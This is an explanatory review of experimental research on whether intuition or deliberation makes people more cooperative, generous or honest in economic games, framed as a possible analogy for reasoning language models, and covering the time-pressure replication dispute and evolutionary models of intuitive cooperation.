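# Does deliberation make people more or less ethical? The dual-process evidence and its use as an analogy for reasoning language models

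## What does it mean to ask whether deliberation makes people more ethical?

Psychologists and economists have tested for about two decades whether people behave better on impulse or after stopping to think. Most of the evidence comes from short games played for real money, in which participants can help others, share or tell the truth at some cost to themselves. Experimenters rush some participants, make others wait, and compare the two groups' choices. Developers now train language models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the human findings seem like an obvious basis for guessing whether this reasoning improves a model's conduct.

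The vocabulary comes from dual-process theory, which holds that choices arise from an interplay between fast, low-effort intuition and slow, effortful deliberation. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. On the classical account, intuition supplies a default response, and deliberation either accepts or replaces it. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, treats speed and effort only as typical signs of the two kinds of thinking, so a quick answer may still involve some deliberation. De Neys (2023) concedes in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that the theory sets no threshold, in seconds or in mental load, at which intuition ends and deliberation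 begins.

Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little justification for separating intuition from deliberation and prefer to treat reasoning as a decision that weighs several cues at once. Even if they are right, experiments can still test whether people choose differently when they have more time.

Many people already believe that deliberation is better than intuition, at least for hard problems. In the 13 studies of *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025), participants rated short descriptions of people who reasoned either by gut feeling or by slow reflection. They rated the reflective person higher even when both had been equally accurate, and they did so under time pressure too. When they could bet on one of four such people to solve a problem, 76.8% chose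 the accurate deliberator and 21.6% the equally accurate intuitive thinker. Two older language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, gave similar ratings, probably because their training text reflects the same belief. These studies covered complex reasoning tasks, not moral conduct. People don't prefer deliberation for everything, however. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier surveys in which people favoured intuition for matters of taste and self-expression.

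### The rival answers

One view is that people are selfish by impulse and that reason restrains them. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, call this the deliberate-morality view and describe it as the traditional one in economics and biology. It implies that people who are rushed or distracted will keep more money for themselves. The opposing intuitive-morality view holds that people are inclined to cooperate, but reason their way out of it when they see that selfishness would benefit them. Its best-known form, the social heuristics hypothesis, attributes this inclination to habits that are useful in daily life.

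De Neys rejects an assumption both camps share, that intuition can produce only one of the two choices. He argues that a first impulse can be selfish or generous, and that deliberation usually confirms it and only rarely reverses it. If he is right, hurrying people should change their choices little on average, and differences between people should matter more than differences in thinking time.

The dispute is limited to cases where a person's own interest conflicts with a stranger's or the group's. No one disputes, for example, that parents share food with their children without thinking about it.

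What people aim for when they deliberate also matters. Grossmann and colleagues found that laypeople recognise two sorts of careful judgement, a "rational" sort that follows rules and serves one's own ends and a "reasonable" sort that attends to fairness and circumstances. They also describe earlier experiments in which participants cooperated more when told to be reasonable than when told to be rational, but took about as long to decide. Participants who are told only to think carefully are left to choose between those aims themselves.

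### The games

Most experiments use one-shot games, which people play once with anonymous partners, so that reputation and retaliation cannot matter.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. Suppose four players have $4 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If all four give everything, the pot of $16 becomes $32 and each player ends with $8. If one player keeps the $4 while the others give everything, the pot of $12 becomes $24 and each player gets $6, so the free-rider ends with $10 and the others with $6. If nobody gives, each player ends with $4.

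| How many of the other three give $4 | A player who gives $4 ends with | A player who keeps $4 ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 | $4 |
| 1 | $4 | $6 |
| 2 | $6 | $8 |
| 3 | $8 | $10 |

In every row, a player earns $2 more by keeping the money, whatever the others do. In general, a player who starts with *e* and contributes *c* ends with *e* − *c* + *m* × (the sum of all contributions). The dilemma exists when *m* is between 1/*n* and 1, where *n* is the number of players. Here *m* is 0.5, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to each of the four players, including the giver. Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, had Italian children play this same game with candies instead of dollars. The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict, but with two players who each choose to cooperate or defect.

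In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money, and the other must accept the division. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but across 616 experiments that Capraro cites, the average gift was 28.3% of the money. Few people give close to that average, because gifts cluster at zero and at half.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum such as $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer of $2 therefore costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones.

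Two other tasks measure honesty. In a deception game, a player can gain by sending another player a false message. Margoni and colleagues privately assigned each child to a green or a yellow group, then asked the child which group it was. A child who lied got three candies and the partner got one, while telling the truth reversed the amounts. In a die-roll task, participants roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a group average of 4.5 would be strong evidence of cheating, but it would not show who cheated. Lying in the deception game leaves another player with fewer candies, whereas a false die report usually costs only the experimenter.

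### Varying thought and counting the result

Researchers have several ways to vary or measure deliberation, and they argue over how well each one works:

- Under time pressure participants must answer within a set limit, often ten seconds, and under time delay they may answer only after it.
- Cognitive load occupies attention during the choice, for example with a string of digits to remember or a series of tones to sort.
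- Writing prompts ask people to recall a time when gut feeling, or careful thought, served them well, and simpler versions just tell them to rely on emotion or on reason.
- Instructions in a foreign language make reading less automatic.
- Ego-depletion studies begin with a task that demands self-control, on the disputed assumption that people then have less of it left.
- Brain stimulation uses weak currents or magnetic pulses to alter activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that supports working memory and self-restraint.
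- In a two-response design each person answers first under pressure and again after free reflection.
- The cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles like the bat and ball, changes nothing about how people think; it measures how readily they question a tempting answer.

Experimenters can make participants wait by hiding the answer button for ten seconds, but they cannot make them answer quickly, and some participants always miss the deadline. A compliant-only analysis drops these participants. Those who remain in the time-pressure group are naturally quick, and they may differ from everyone else in other ways, including generosity. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. This preserves a fair comparison but dilutes the effect, because some people in the time-pressure group answered slowly.

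Studies usually report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. De Neys cites a large study of reasoning puzzles in which time pressure and similar constraints lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%, a fall of about ten percentage points, or 16% of the starting level. For cooperation, he cites an average rise of 3.1 points when researchers limit deliberation or favour intuition. If 50 people in 100 cooperate after thinking, about 53 would do so on impulse. An effect of that size can't be seen in a single person, and detecting it reliably takes thousands of participants. A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty around such an estimate, and when the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

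The 3.1-point figure comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments into one estimate. Pooling reduces random error, but researchers have to decide which experiments to include. Capraro describes meta-analyses of cooperation that disagreed partly because one researcher counted returning a stranger's lost glove as cooperation and others counted it as altruism. Published studies may also be unrepresentative if null results go unpublished.

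Preregistration, in which researchers publicly post their plan before they collect data, also keeps them from quietly picking whichever comparison happened to work. It can be partial, as when De Neys and Raoelison registered the question and design of their human studies but no specific analyses. Margoni and colleagues did not preregister their studies.

### Which behaviour counts as ethical?

Cooperating, giving, telling the truth and punishing unfairness can all be called ethical, but the same people do not always do all of them. Margoni and colleagues had 537 children aged 3 to 10 play a set of games and found that contributing to the shared pot, giving in the dictator game and telling the truth tended to go together. Punishing unfairness was not part of this pattern, and children who scored high on the shared tendency were, if anything, more willing to accept a low offer in the ultimatum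 game. Cooperating and giving do not always go together either. According to Capraro, people who give in the dictator game typically cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but many who cooperate give nothing as dictators.

Rejected offers are especially hard to interpret. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 may be defending a norm of fairness, or may dislike getting less than the other player. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) checked how people who rejected unfair offers divided money in the dictator game, and found both fair-minded punishers and spiteful ones. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that people with a record of extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory punished unfair offers no more often than ordinary controls. So if time pressure raises the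 rejection rate, that doesn't show that impulse makes people more just.

Mieth and colleagues avoided part of this problem by separating the two decisions. Their 206 participants first played a prisoner's dilemma and could then pay to reduce their partner's earnings. Under cognitive load, people cooperated less, and cooperators were less inclined to punish partners who had cheated them. But load also made people somewhat more willing to punish regardless of what their partner had done, and a simple count of punishments would have combined the two effects.

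A different weakness of contributions to a public good is that some players may not understand the game. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when they played with computerised partners, which gain nothing from contributions, and that contributions fell fastest when players could see their own earnings and learn from them. Wang and colleagues replied in 2024 that after a thorough quiz only 2.5% to 4% of players misunderstood. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points to another question in the same data, which asked whether a player's most profitable contribution in a given round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, as the table above shows, yet 74% got it wrong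 after passing the quiz. In a separate sample of 2,042 people, about 40% failed a comprehension question.

*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports some evidence that participants did understand the task. Only 2.8% said they had not fully understood it, and contributions did not look like random choices. But this evidence is weak, because people with a firm but mistaken idea of the rules would also say they understood them and would not choose at random.

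Extra time to think can lower contributions without making players less kind, because it also gives confused players a chance to work out the rules. A hurried player might give $4 in the mistaken belief that this will prompt the others to give, while a player with more time spots the error and keeps the money.

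## Why might a first impulse be cooperative?

The social heuristics hypothesis explains cooperation between strangers as a habit carried over from daily life. Most people deal repeatedly with the same relatives, neighbours and colleagues. Anyone who cheats them loses their help and damages their own reputation with others, so cooperation usually pays in the long run. With practice, people come to cooperate by default, without working out whether it pays this time. A one-shot laboratory game with anonymous partners looks enough like ordinary life to trigger the habit. A participant who stops to think may then notice that nobody can retaliate or tell others, and so keep the money.

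According to the hypothesis, intuition depends on experience. Someone who has lived among reliable people will have a cooperative first impulse, and someone whom others have mostly cheated will have a selfish one. Deliberation always favours whatever pays the person most in the present situation, which in a one-shot game is selfishness, whatever the person's history. In such games, thinking should therefore lower cooperation among people with cooperative habits, change little among the rest, and make no one more cooperative. Margoni and colleagues cite evidence that promoting intuition raises cooperation most in high-trust environments, which fits this prediction.

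The hypothesis predicts that deliberation reduces cooperation only when cooperating cannot benefit the giver. David Rand, who developed the hypothesis with colleagues, tested this in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies with 17,647 participants. He found 17.3% more cooperation when experimenters promoted intuition over deliberation in games where cooperating could not benefit the giver, but no significant difference in games where it could. A large replication later cast doubt on the effect in one-shot games, but the prediction still distinguishes the hypothesis from the simpler claim that people are nice by nature.

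### The Bear and Rand model

In 2016 Adam Bear and Rand modelled the argument mathematically to find out which mixtures of intuition and deliberation natural selection would favour. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates their model as the baseline for a more general version. Agents meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. The game is repeated with probability *p* and one-shot with probability 1 − *p*. Cooperating costs the agent *c* and gives the partner a larger benefit *b*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, an agent's payoffs are as follows.

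| Game and choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, cooperate | 3 | −1 |
| One-shot, defect | 4 | 0 |
| Repeated, cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Repeated, defect | 0 | 0 |

The zero payoffs in the repeated game are a simplification. An agent who exploits a partner gains in the first round, while the partner loses in that round and then stops cooperating for good. Averaged over a very long game, the gain and the loss are both close to zero.

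An agent acting on intuition cannot tell which game it is in, so it makes the same choice in both. It has to deliberate to find out, which takes time and attention it could have used for something else. This loss is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each encounter, with every value equally likely. An agent's strategy consists of its intuitive choice, its choice in each game after deliberating, and *T*, the largest loss it will accept in order to deliberate.

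An agent whose intuition is to cooperate gains nothing from deliberating if the game turns out to be repeated, because it cooperates either way. If the game turns out to be one-shot, deliberating leads it to defect instead, which raises its payoff by *c*. In the table, it gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. The game is one-shot with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected gain from deliberating is *c*(1 − *p*). The agent should deliberate if the payoff it gives up to do so is no more than this gain, and otherwise go with its intuition, which gives *T* = *c*(1 − *p*).

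Suppose 60% of games are repeated. Then *T* is 0.4, and since deliberation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent deliberates in 40% of its encounters. It cooperates in every repeated game and in 60% of one-shot games, so it defects in only 16% of all games. If 90% of games are repeated, *T* drops to 0.1 and the agent cooperates in 90% of one-shot games. In this model, agents cooperate more often in one-shot games when those games are rarer, because deliberation is then less likely to benefit them.

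According to Bear and colleagues, this strategy is stable when *p* > *c*/*b*. An intuitive cooperator who doesn't check loses *c*(1 − *p*) on average by cooperating in one-shot games. An intuitive defector living among cooperators loses *p*(*b* − *c*) on average by missing out on cooperation in repeated games. The cooperator loses less when *c*(1 − *p*) < *p*(*b* − *c*), which simplifies to the same condition, *p* > *c*/*b*. With the payoffs above, more than a quarter of games must be repeated.

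Always defecting without deliberating is also stable, at any value of *p*. An agent among defectors gains nothing by discovering that a game is repeated, because it gets zero whatever it does. The model ranks two stable strategies by what each earns in a population split evenly between them. Intuitive cooperators earn more once *p* reaches about 0.3.

Bear and Rand concluded that "evolution never favors strategies for which deliberation increases cooperation". This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that all costs of deliberation are equally likely. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) challenges that assumption. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) concede that under other distributions, selection can produce agents who defect on impulse but cooperate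 after deliberating when the game is repeated. Deliberating is worthwhile for such an agent only if its partners also deliberate, which they will if the cost of deliberation is often close to zero. But in a one-shot game these agents defect whether they deliberate or not, so time pressure would not change their choice. The model's prediction that deliberation never raises one-shot cooperation therefore still holds.

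The result also holds when Bear and colleagues allow for errors in deliberation. An agent who mistakes a repeated game for a one-shot game loses 3, while one who correctly identifies a one-shot game saves only 1. With these payoffs, if deliberation is right 90% of the time, agents do best by never deliberating when more than three-quarters of games are repeated. When intuition can partly distinguish the two kinds of game, deliberation can increase cooperation in repeated games, but still not in one-shot ones.

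Mosleh and Rand place the agents in a network where each one plays only with its neighbours. Intuitive cooperation evolves more easily when agents have fewer neighbours, because cooperators then cluster and mostly meet each other. Mosleh and Rand also point out that the process can equally represent genetic inheritance or people imitating successful neighbours. The model therefore doesn't settle whether the cooperative impulse is inborn or learned.

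Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that no altruist could survive in such a world. An altruist who recognises a one-shot game still wants to cooperate, so altruists earn less than defectors in these games and die out. Yet many people seem to be altruists. They reward and punish others at their own expense, and reward areas of their brains become more active when they choose to give to charity. Myrseth and Wollbrant conclude that we can't use a model in which cooperation is only a spillover from self-interest to determine whether human cooperation is intuitive.

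Bear and Rand replied that their model is consistent with altruism because it specifies what agents do but leaves their motives open. An agent who cooperates out of habit in a one-shot game loses *c* and gains nothing in return, and the habit may work through sympathy or the pleasure of giving. This is a fair answer for impulsive kindness, but it doesn't cover someone who has thought the matter over, knows that nobody will ever find out, and gives anyway. Such agents don't persist in the 2016 model, and in the 2017 version agents who deliberate in a one-shot game cooperate only when they misread it. So if many people knowingly give after long reflection, the model is missing something about deliberation, even if it is right about intuition.

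### Rival explanations

The self-control account is another name for the deliberate-morality view that reason restrains selfish impulses. Mieth and colleagues found that cooperation dropped under cognitive load, which supports this account. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure and ego depletion, which leave people very little capacity to deliberate, also favoured selfish reactions. The paper suggests a compromise with the social heuristics hypothesis. On this view, people need a little thought to recognise that an unfamiliar game resembles something they know, and only then can they apply a habit to it. They act selfishly with no thought, cooperate with a little because they see the resemblance, and act selfishly again with more because they notice the difference.

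This idea would reconcile experiments with opposite results, but it is openly speculative. It is also hard to test until someone specifies in advance how much thought produces the most cooperation, because otherwise it is compatible with cooperation rising, falling or staying the same under time pressure.

Nativists agree that the first impulse can be cooperative but attribute it to evolution. Margoni and colleagues review evidence that infants expect others to divide things fairly, avoid harm and support their own group, and that they prefer givers to takers. Toddlers also help unfamiliar adults. Because children under three have little control over their actions and have had limited social input, nativists infer that these tendencies come from evolved systems, which may still shape adult decisions. The inference is stronger for what infants expect and like than for what they do. Infants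 can expect fairness without giving anything up, whereas helping and sharing appear later, and more complex forms of cooperation later still.

Capraro published a third alternative in 2024. He keeps the idea of learned heuristics but argues that they serve self-preservation. In his account, people acting on intuition avoid being harmed and dislike getting less than others. They also avoid harming others, especially when doing so might bring harm on themselves. Unlike the social heuristics hypothesis, the theory does not specify what deliberation leads people to do.

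Capraro built it from a meta-analysis that covered much more than cooperation. The table shows the pooled results for adults from Capraro's work and several related meta-analyses, as Margoni and colleagues summarise them.

| Behaviour | What happens when experimenters promote intuition |
|---|---|
| Cooperating | Generally more cooperation |
| Giving in the dictator game | No reliable effect |
| Trusting a partner, or repaying trust | No reliable effect |
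| Lying when the victim is abstract, such as the experimenter | More lying |
| Lying when the victim is another participant | No such increase |
| Telling the truth when finding the most profitable answer takes effort | More truth-telling |
| Making offers in the ultimatum game | Higher offers |
| Responding to low ultimatum offers | More rejections |
| Harming one person directly to save several | More refusals |
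| Harming one person as a side effect of saving several | No reliable effect |

Self-preservation can explain several contrasts here that a general habit of kindness would not. Intuition raises offers in the ultimatum game, where a proposer who offers too little may end up with nothing, but not in the dictator game, where there is no such risk. Similarly, another participant might resent a lie and want to retaliate, but an abstract victim can't. *Altruism, fast and slow* independently supports the null result for dictators. It pools 60 experiments and estimates an overall effect of −0.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

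Cooperation fits Capraro's theory less well. Free-riders can exploit a player who puts money into a common pot, so someone whose first concern was to avoid harm might well keep the money. One could reply that refusing to contribute invites retaliation, but then the instinct to avoid harm could explain either choice. Capraro also devised the theory to organise these results, so its match with them is only weak evidence for it. A successful prediction about behaviour that the meta-analysis did not include would be stronger evidence.

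### Can experimenters create a cooperative habit?

If first impulses are habits, rewarding different behavior should change them. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this in *Habits of Virtue* with 96 people at a Harvard laboratory. Participants first played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, about 50 rounds in total, under one of two sets of rules.

Under the cooperative rules, each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. Each player earned 4 units a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5. If half of a player's partners always defect and half play tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move), playing tit-for-tat earns an expected 19.5 units a game, and always defecting earns only 10. Under the uncooperative rules,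 the chance of another round was one in eight, and defecting against a cooperator earned 6. Defecting then gained 2 units immediately and lost, on average, less than half a unit in later rounds. As intended, cooperation became common under the cooperative rules and rare under the uncooperative ones.

Everyone then played the same one-shot games. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7% of the money, compared with 9.5% for people from the uncooperative environment. The cooperative group also returned more to partners who had trusted them, 33.7% compared with 22.1%. Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperative group would not be richer by this point, and the two groups reported similar moods.

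Peysakhovich and Rand also tested whether participants had simply learned what sort of people they were dealing with. In an online version, 237 Americans divided money with recipients who had taken no part in the earlier games. Those from the cooperative environment still gave more, 27.4% against 16.5%. In a further laboratory experiment with 122 people, the cooperative environment also made participants more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards others.

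The social heuristics hypothesis implies that this training should work on intuition, and so should have less effect on people who readily question their impulses. Peysakhovich and Rand gave everyone a cognitive reflection test. In the first experiment, they found that the environment had a clear effect on later generosity among the 65 people who got at least one answer wrong, but detected no effect among the 31 who got everything right. This is suggestive, but 31 people is a small group, the experiment did not hurry anyone or slow them down, and people who do well on the test differ from others in more than reflectiveness.

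Every group went through the first stage, so the experiment can't show whether one environment made people kinder or the other made them meaner. Compared with the average dictator gift of 28.3%, the results look more like a drop in giving under the uncooperative rules than a rise under the cooperative ones, although comparisons across studies are rough. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since participants presumably arrived with cooperative habits.

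Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018), in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found much less carry-over. Their 168 participants played under both continuation rules, half starting with long games and half with short ones. When play switched from long games to short, cooperation at first fell only from 48% in the last long round to 40% in the first short one, but it soon fell further. When play switched from short games to long, cooperation rose immediately from 18% to 55%. People seem to have responded to the incentives as much as they followed a habit.

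At the end, Arechar and colleagues had everyone play a dictator game. Those who had just finished the long, cooperative games gave 18.95% of the money, and those who had just finished the short ones gave 19.58%. Everyone had played both kinds of game by then, so the two influences may have cancelled out. Even so, a habit strong enough to explain the Harvard results might have made giving differ depending on which games came last.

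Habits formed with a machine may also carry over to interactions with people. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, participants paired with a bot cooperated less than those paired with a person, and they still cooperated less after moving to a new human partner.

All these experiments change habits for minutes at most. They make it plausible that experience shapes first impulses, but they can't show that the impulses adults had before the experiment came from years of everyday interactions.

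### Rushed and delayed children

Studying children can show how first impulses change with age. Margoni and colleagues randomly assigned half of the 3- to 10-year-olds in their study to answer within ten seconds and made the other half wait at least ten seconds. About 95% of the rushed children met the deadline, far more than in many adult studies. The researchers then gave each child a single score for prosociality, based on what contributing, giving and truth-telling have in common.

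At age 3, rushed children scored 0.66 higher on this scale than children who had to wait (95% CI 0.35 to 0.97). The gap shrank by about 0.11 with each year of age, which would close it at around nine, and the researchers found no significant gap among the 9- and 10-year-olds. Rushed children scored about the same at every age, so the gap closed because, among children who had to wait, older ones were more prosocial than younger ones.

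The effect varied across the games and was by far the largest for honesty. At age 3, rushed children lied about 41 percentage points less often than delayed children. They also contributed more to the common pot, but the confidence interval for the difference just included zero. The dictator game showed no evidence of a difference. Under time pressure, older children were less honest than younger ones, so the stable intuition in the paper's title describes the combined score and not every behaviour in it.

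Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result. The children heard the instructions without a time limit, only 2% failed a comprehension check, and in most games hurrying did not push the youngest towards random choices. The effect of the ten-second wait is less certain, because for a three-year-old, ten seconds in front of four candies may be a test of patience more than a chance to deliberate. Since every child was either rushed or delayed, the study can't show whether hurrying made the youngest more honest or waiting made them less so.

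If the wait did lead to deliberation, the findings are hard to reconcile with the social heuristics hypothesis. Older children are better at working out what benefits them, so those who had time to think should have become more selfish with age. Instead they became more prosocial. Margoni and colleagues connect this with classical theories of moral development, in which children take several years to become able to reflect on abstract moral rules and apply them. The findings don't conflict with Capraro's theory, because it doesn't cover deliberation.

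Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that the findings on intuition don't distinguish between the social heuristics hypothesis and nativism. They had planned to derive opposing predictions from the two theories but gave this up while revising the paper. If prosocial impulses are innate, they should appear early and may last. If children learn them, they could also appear early, because a three-year-old has spent its whole life in a family where people mostly help and trust one another. The impulses would then persist as long as people at school treated one another in much the same way.

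Learned impulses could also have weakened, if school was more competitive, or strengthened through repeated use. A clear change in either direction would have been evidence of how experience shapes intuition, but cooperation among rushed children showed no clear change with age, which both theories allow. An earlier study of adolescents, using a similar manipulation, found that intuition made them more selfish in a public goods game, so a decline may come after age 10. Even a decline would be hard to attribute to experience without a measure of how cooperative each child's surroundings were, and the children in the Milan study all came from kindergartens and schools serving middle-income families.

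## Do people cooperate more when they must decide fast?

For adults, the best-known evidence of a cooperative first impulse comes from experiments that David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published in 2012. They first timed the decisions of 212 participants in a one-shot public goods game and found that those who decided faster contributed more. That alone proves little about impulse, because someone who is sure they want to give may need less time to decide.

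So Rand, Greene and Nowak controlled the timing themselves. In an online experiment with 680 people, they told some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds. They repeated this with 211 college students in a laboratory. Both times they reported larger contributions under time pressure. Another 343 people played without a time limit but first wrote about an occasion when intuition, or careful reasoning, had turned out well or badly. Those who wrote about intuition turning out well or careful reasoning turning out badly gave more than the others.

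Rand, Greene and Nowak took the results as support for the social heuristics hypothesis. Their paper soon became influential, and other researchers began to check it. The main dispute was about which participants the original analysis had included.

### People who answered too late

Rand, Greene and Nowak left about half of the people under time pressure out of their main comparison because they took longer than ten seconds. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) gives the laboratory result with and without the people who missed the time limits. Among people who kept to the limits, contributions were 15.3 percentage points higher under time pressure than after a delay. With everyone included, people under time pressure gave 49.4% of their money and delayed people gave 40.8%. The 95% confidence interval for that 8.6-point gap runs from −1.8 to 19.0,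 which includes zero.

Tinghög, Andersson and Bonn (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, argued that Rand, Greene and Nowak's result came from excluding some participants. They ran five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries, and no experiment confirmed that time pressure increases cooperation. Rand, Greene and Nowak replied that, with everyone included, their difference was significant when the online and laboratory data were combined. The difference was not significant in either experiment alone.

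Dropping late answers can make time pressure appear to increase giving when it has no effect. For example, suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, half decide slowly and give 50%, and time pressure changes nobody's choice. Random assignment puts equal numbers of both kinds in each group, so both groups average 60%. The slow people under time pressure miss the deadline. If the researchers drop them, only quick people remain in that group, and its average rises to 70%. The delay group still averages 60%, because everyone in it can wait ten seconds and nobody is dropped.

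| Who is counted | Time pressure | Time delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Only people who kept to the time limit | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The false effect equals the share of people who miss the deadline multiplied by the difference in giving between those who meet it and those who miss it, which here is 0.5 × 20, or ten points. If slower people gave more, the bias would reverse and hide a real effect. But in Rand, Greene and Nowak's own timing data, quicker people gave more, so excluding people who missed the deadline probably biased their experiments in favour of the hypothesis.

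There is a case for excluding late answers, though, because counting people who ignored the deadline as rushed dilutes any true effect. Rand later defended the exclusion by arguing that the characteristics researchers had measured did not predict who complied. But critics reanalysed data his group published in 2014 and found that participants who complied did differ from the rest. Even if the two groups had matched on everything measured, they could still have differed in the trait that matters here, which is how generous they were to begin with.

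In 2014 Rand's group pooled 15 of their own time-pressure experiments and again found more cooperation under time pressure on average, though the effect varied a good deal. They thought experience explained part of the variation, because people who have played several one-shot games may have learned that cooperating loses money there and may no longer have a cooperative impulse to act on. In *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014) reported confirming several predictions about when, and for whom, time limits change contributions.

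*Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) points out that 27 of the studies in Rand's 2016 meta-analysis used time limits in a social dilemma, and that researchers outside Rand's group conducted 12 of them. None of those 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation.

### The 21-laboratory replication

After failing to reproduce the effect, Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen proposed a much larger test. It was a registered replication, in which many laboratories follow one protocol fixed in advance and the organisers publish every result. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the design throughout. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries tested 3,596 people aged 18 to 34, most of them students.

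The participants played the four-player game described earlier, with $4 each or a similar sum in local currency. They sat in a room with other players, usually at least 12 in all, so that nobody could tell who was in which group of four. Half saw a clock counting down from ten seconds and had to decide before it reached zero. The other half saw a clock counting up and had to think for at least ten seconds. Rand suggested adding the clocks, which the original experiment didn't have, because his later studies had used them.

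Even with a clock in front of them, 65.9% of the people under time pressure answered late, while only 7.5% of the delay group answered too early.

Bouwmeester and colleagues decided in advance to include everyone in their main analysis. In that analysis, people under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, with a confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. They also planned a second analysis if more than a tenth of participants broke the time limits, excluding those participants as the original paper had. In the second analysis, people under time pressure gave 10.37 percentage points more.

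| Who is counted | Number of people | Time pressure minus delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.37 points |
| Only people new to such games | 2,000 | −2.19 points |
| Only people who understood the game | 2,304 | −0.64 points |
| Only people who kept to the time limit | 2,276 | 10.37 points |
| Only people who met all three conditions | 792 | 12.34 points |

The effect appears only when the researchers exclude people who broke the time limit. Rand's group had suggested that experienced participants weaken the effect, and others had suggested that confused participants do. Excluding either group, without also excluding late answers, did not bring the effect back.

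The Copenhagen laboratory is a clear example. Its 107 participants under time pressure gave 53.5% on average and its 109 delayed participants gave 61.0%, so time pressure seemed to lower contributions by 7.5 points. But only 42 of the 107 met the deadline, and they gave 73.3%, while the 65 who were late gave about 41%. Excluding everyone who broke the time limits makes the time-pressure group's average 13.3 points higher than the delayed group's, instead of 7.5 points lower.

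Selection explains the larger figure much more simply than a real effect diluted by late participants. If time pressure raised giving by 10.37 points among the 34.1% who met the deadline and had no effect on the rest, the difference with everyone included would be about 3.5 points, which is above the confidence interval's upper limit of 1.86. For both results to reflect a real effect of that size, time pressure must have lowered contributions among the people who were late. As Bouwmeester and colleagues point out, the hypothesis would then have to explain why missing a deadline makes people more deliberative than an explicit order to stop and think.

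A smaller effect is still possible. By the same arithmetic, a rise of about five points among people who met the deadline would fit the data.

Most participants who missed the deadline still hurried. In 20 of the laboratories, the time-pressure group averaged between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds, compared with 22 to 34 seconds for the delay group. The exception was the laboratory in Allahabad, India, where the time-pressure group averaged 41 seconds, about as long as the delay group, and only 8 of 88 people met the deadline. The instruction evidently failed there, but that laboratory is too small a part of the sample to explain the overall result.

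The effect of time pressure ranged from −9.4 to 7.9 points across the replication's laboratories, which is no more variation than chance would produce if the true effect were the same everywhere. This was the case even though the amount people gave differed widely between laboratories. The time-pressure group gave an average of 44% of their money in Barcelona and 86% in Budapest.

The social heuristics hypothesis attributes cooperative impulses to life among reliable people, so time pressure should raise contributions more among people who trust others. At Rand's suggestion, the laboratories asked participants how far they trusted others. Time pressure did not raise contributions more among trusting people than among distrustful ones. The estimated effect was lower in laboratories with higher average trust, but not significantly so. Bouwmeester and colleagues made 26 comparisons of this kind,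 including by age, gender and previous experience. Two had confidence intervals that excluded zero, and one or two out of 26 would be expected to do so by chance.

### Getting people to answer on time

Bouwmeester and colleagues recommended either finding a way to make people meet the deadline or replacing time limits with another method. Isler and colleagues chose the first. They recruited 935 people in the United Kingdom online, a more varied group than the students in the replication. Only 14% said they had taken part in a public goods experiment before.

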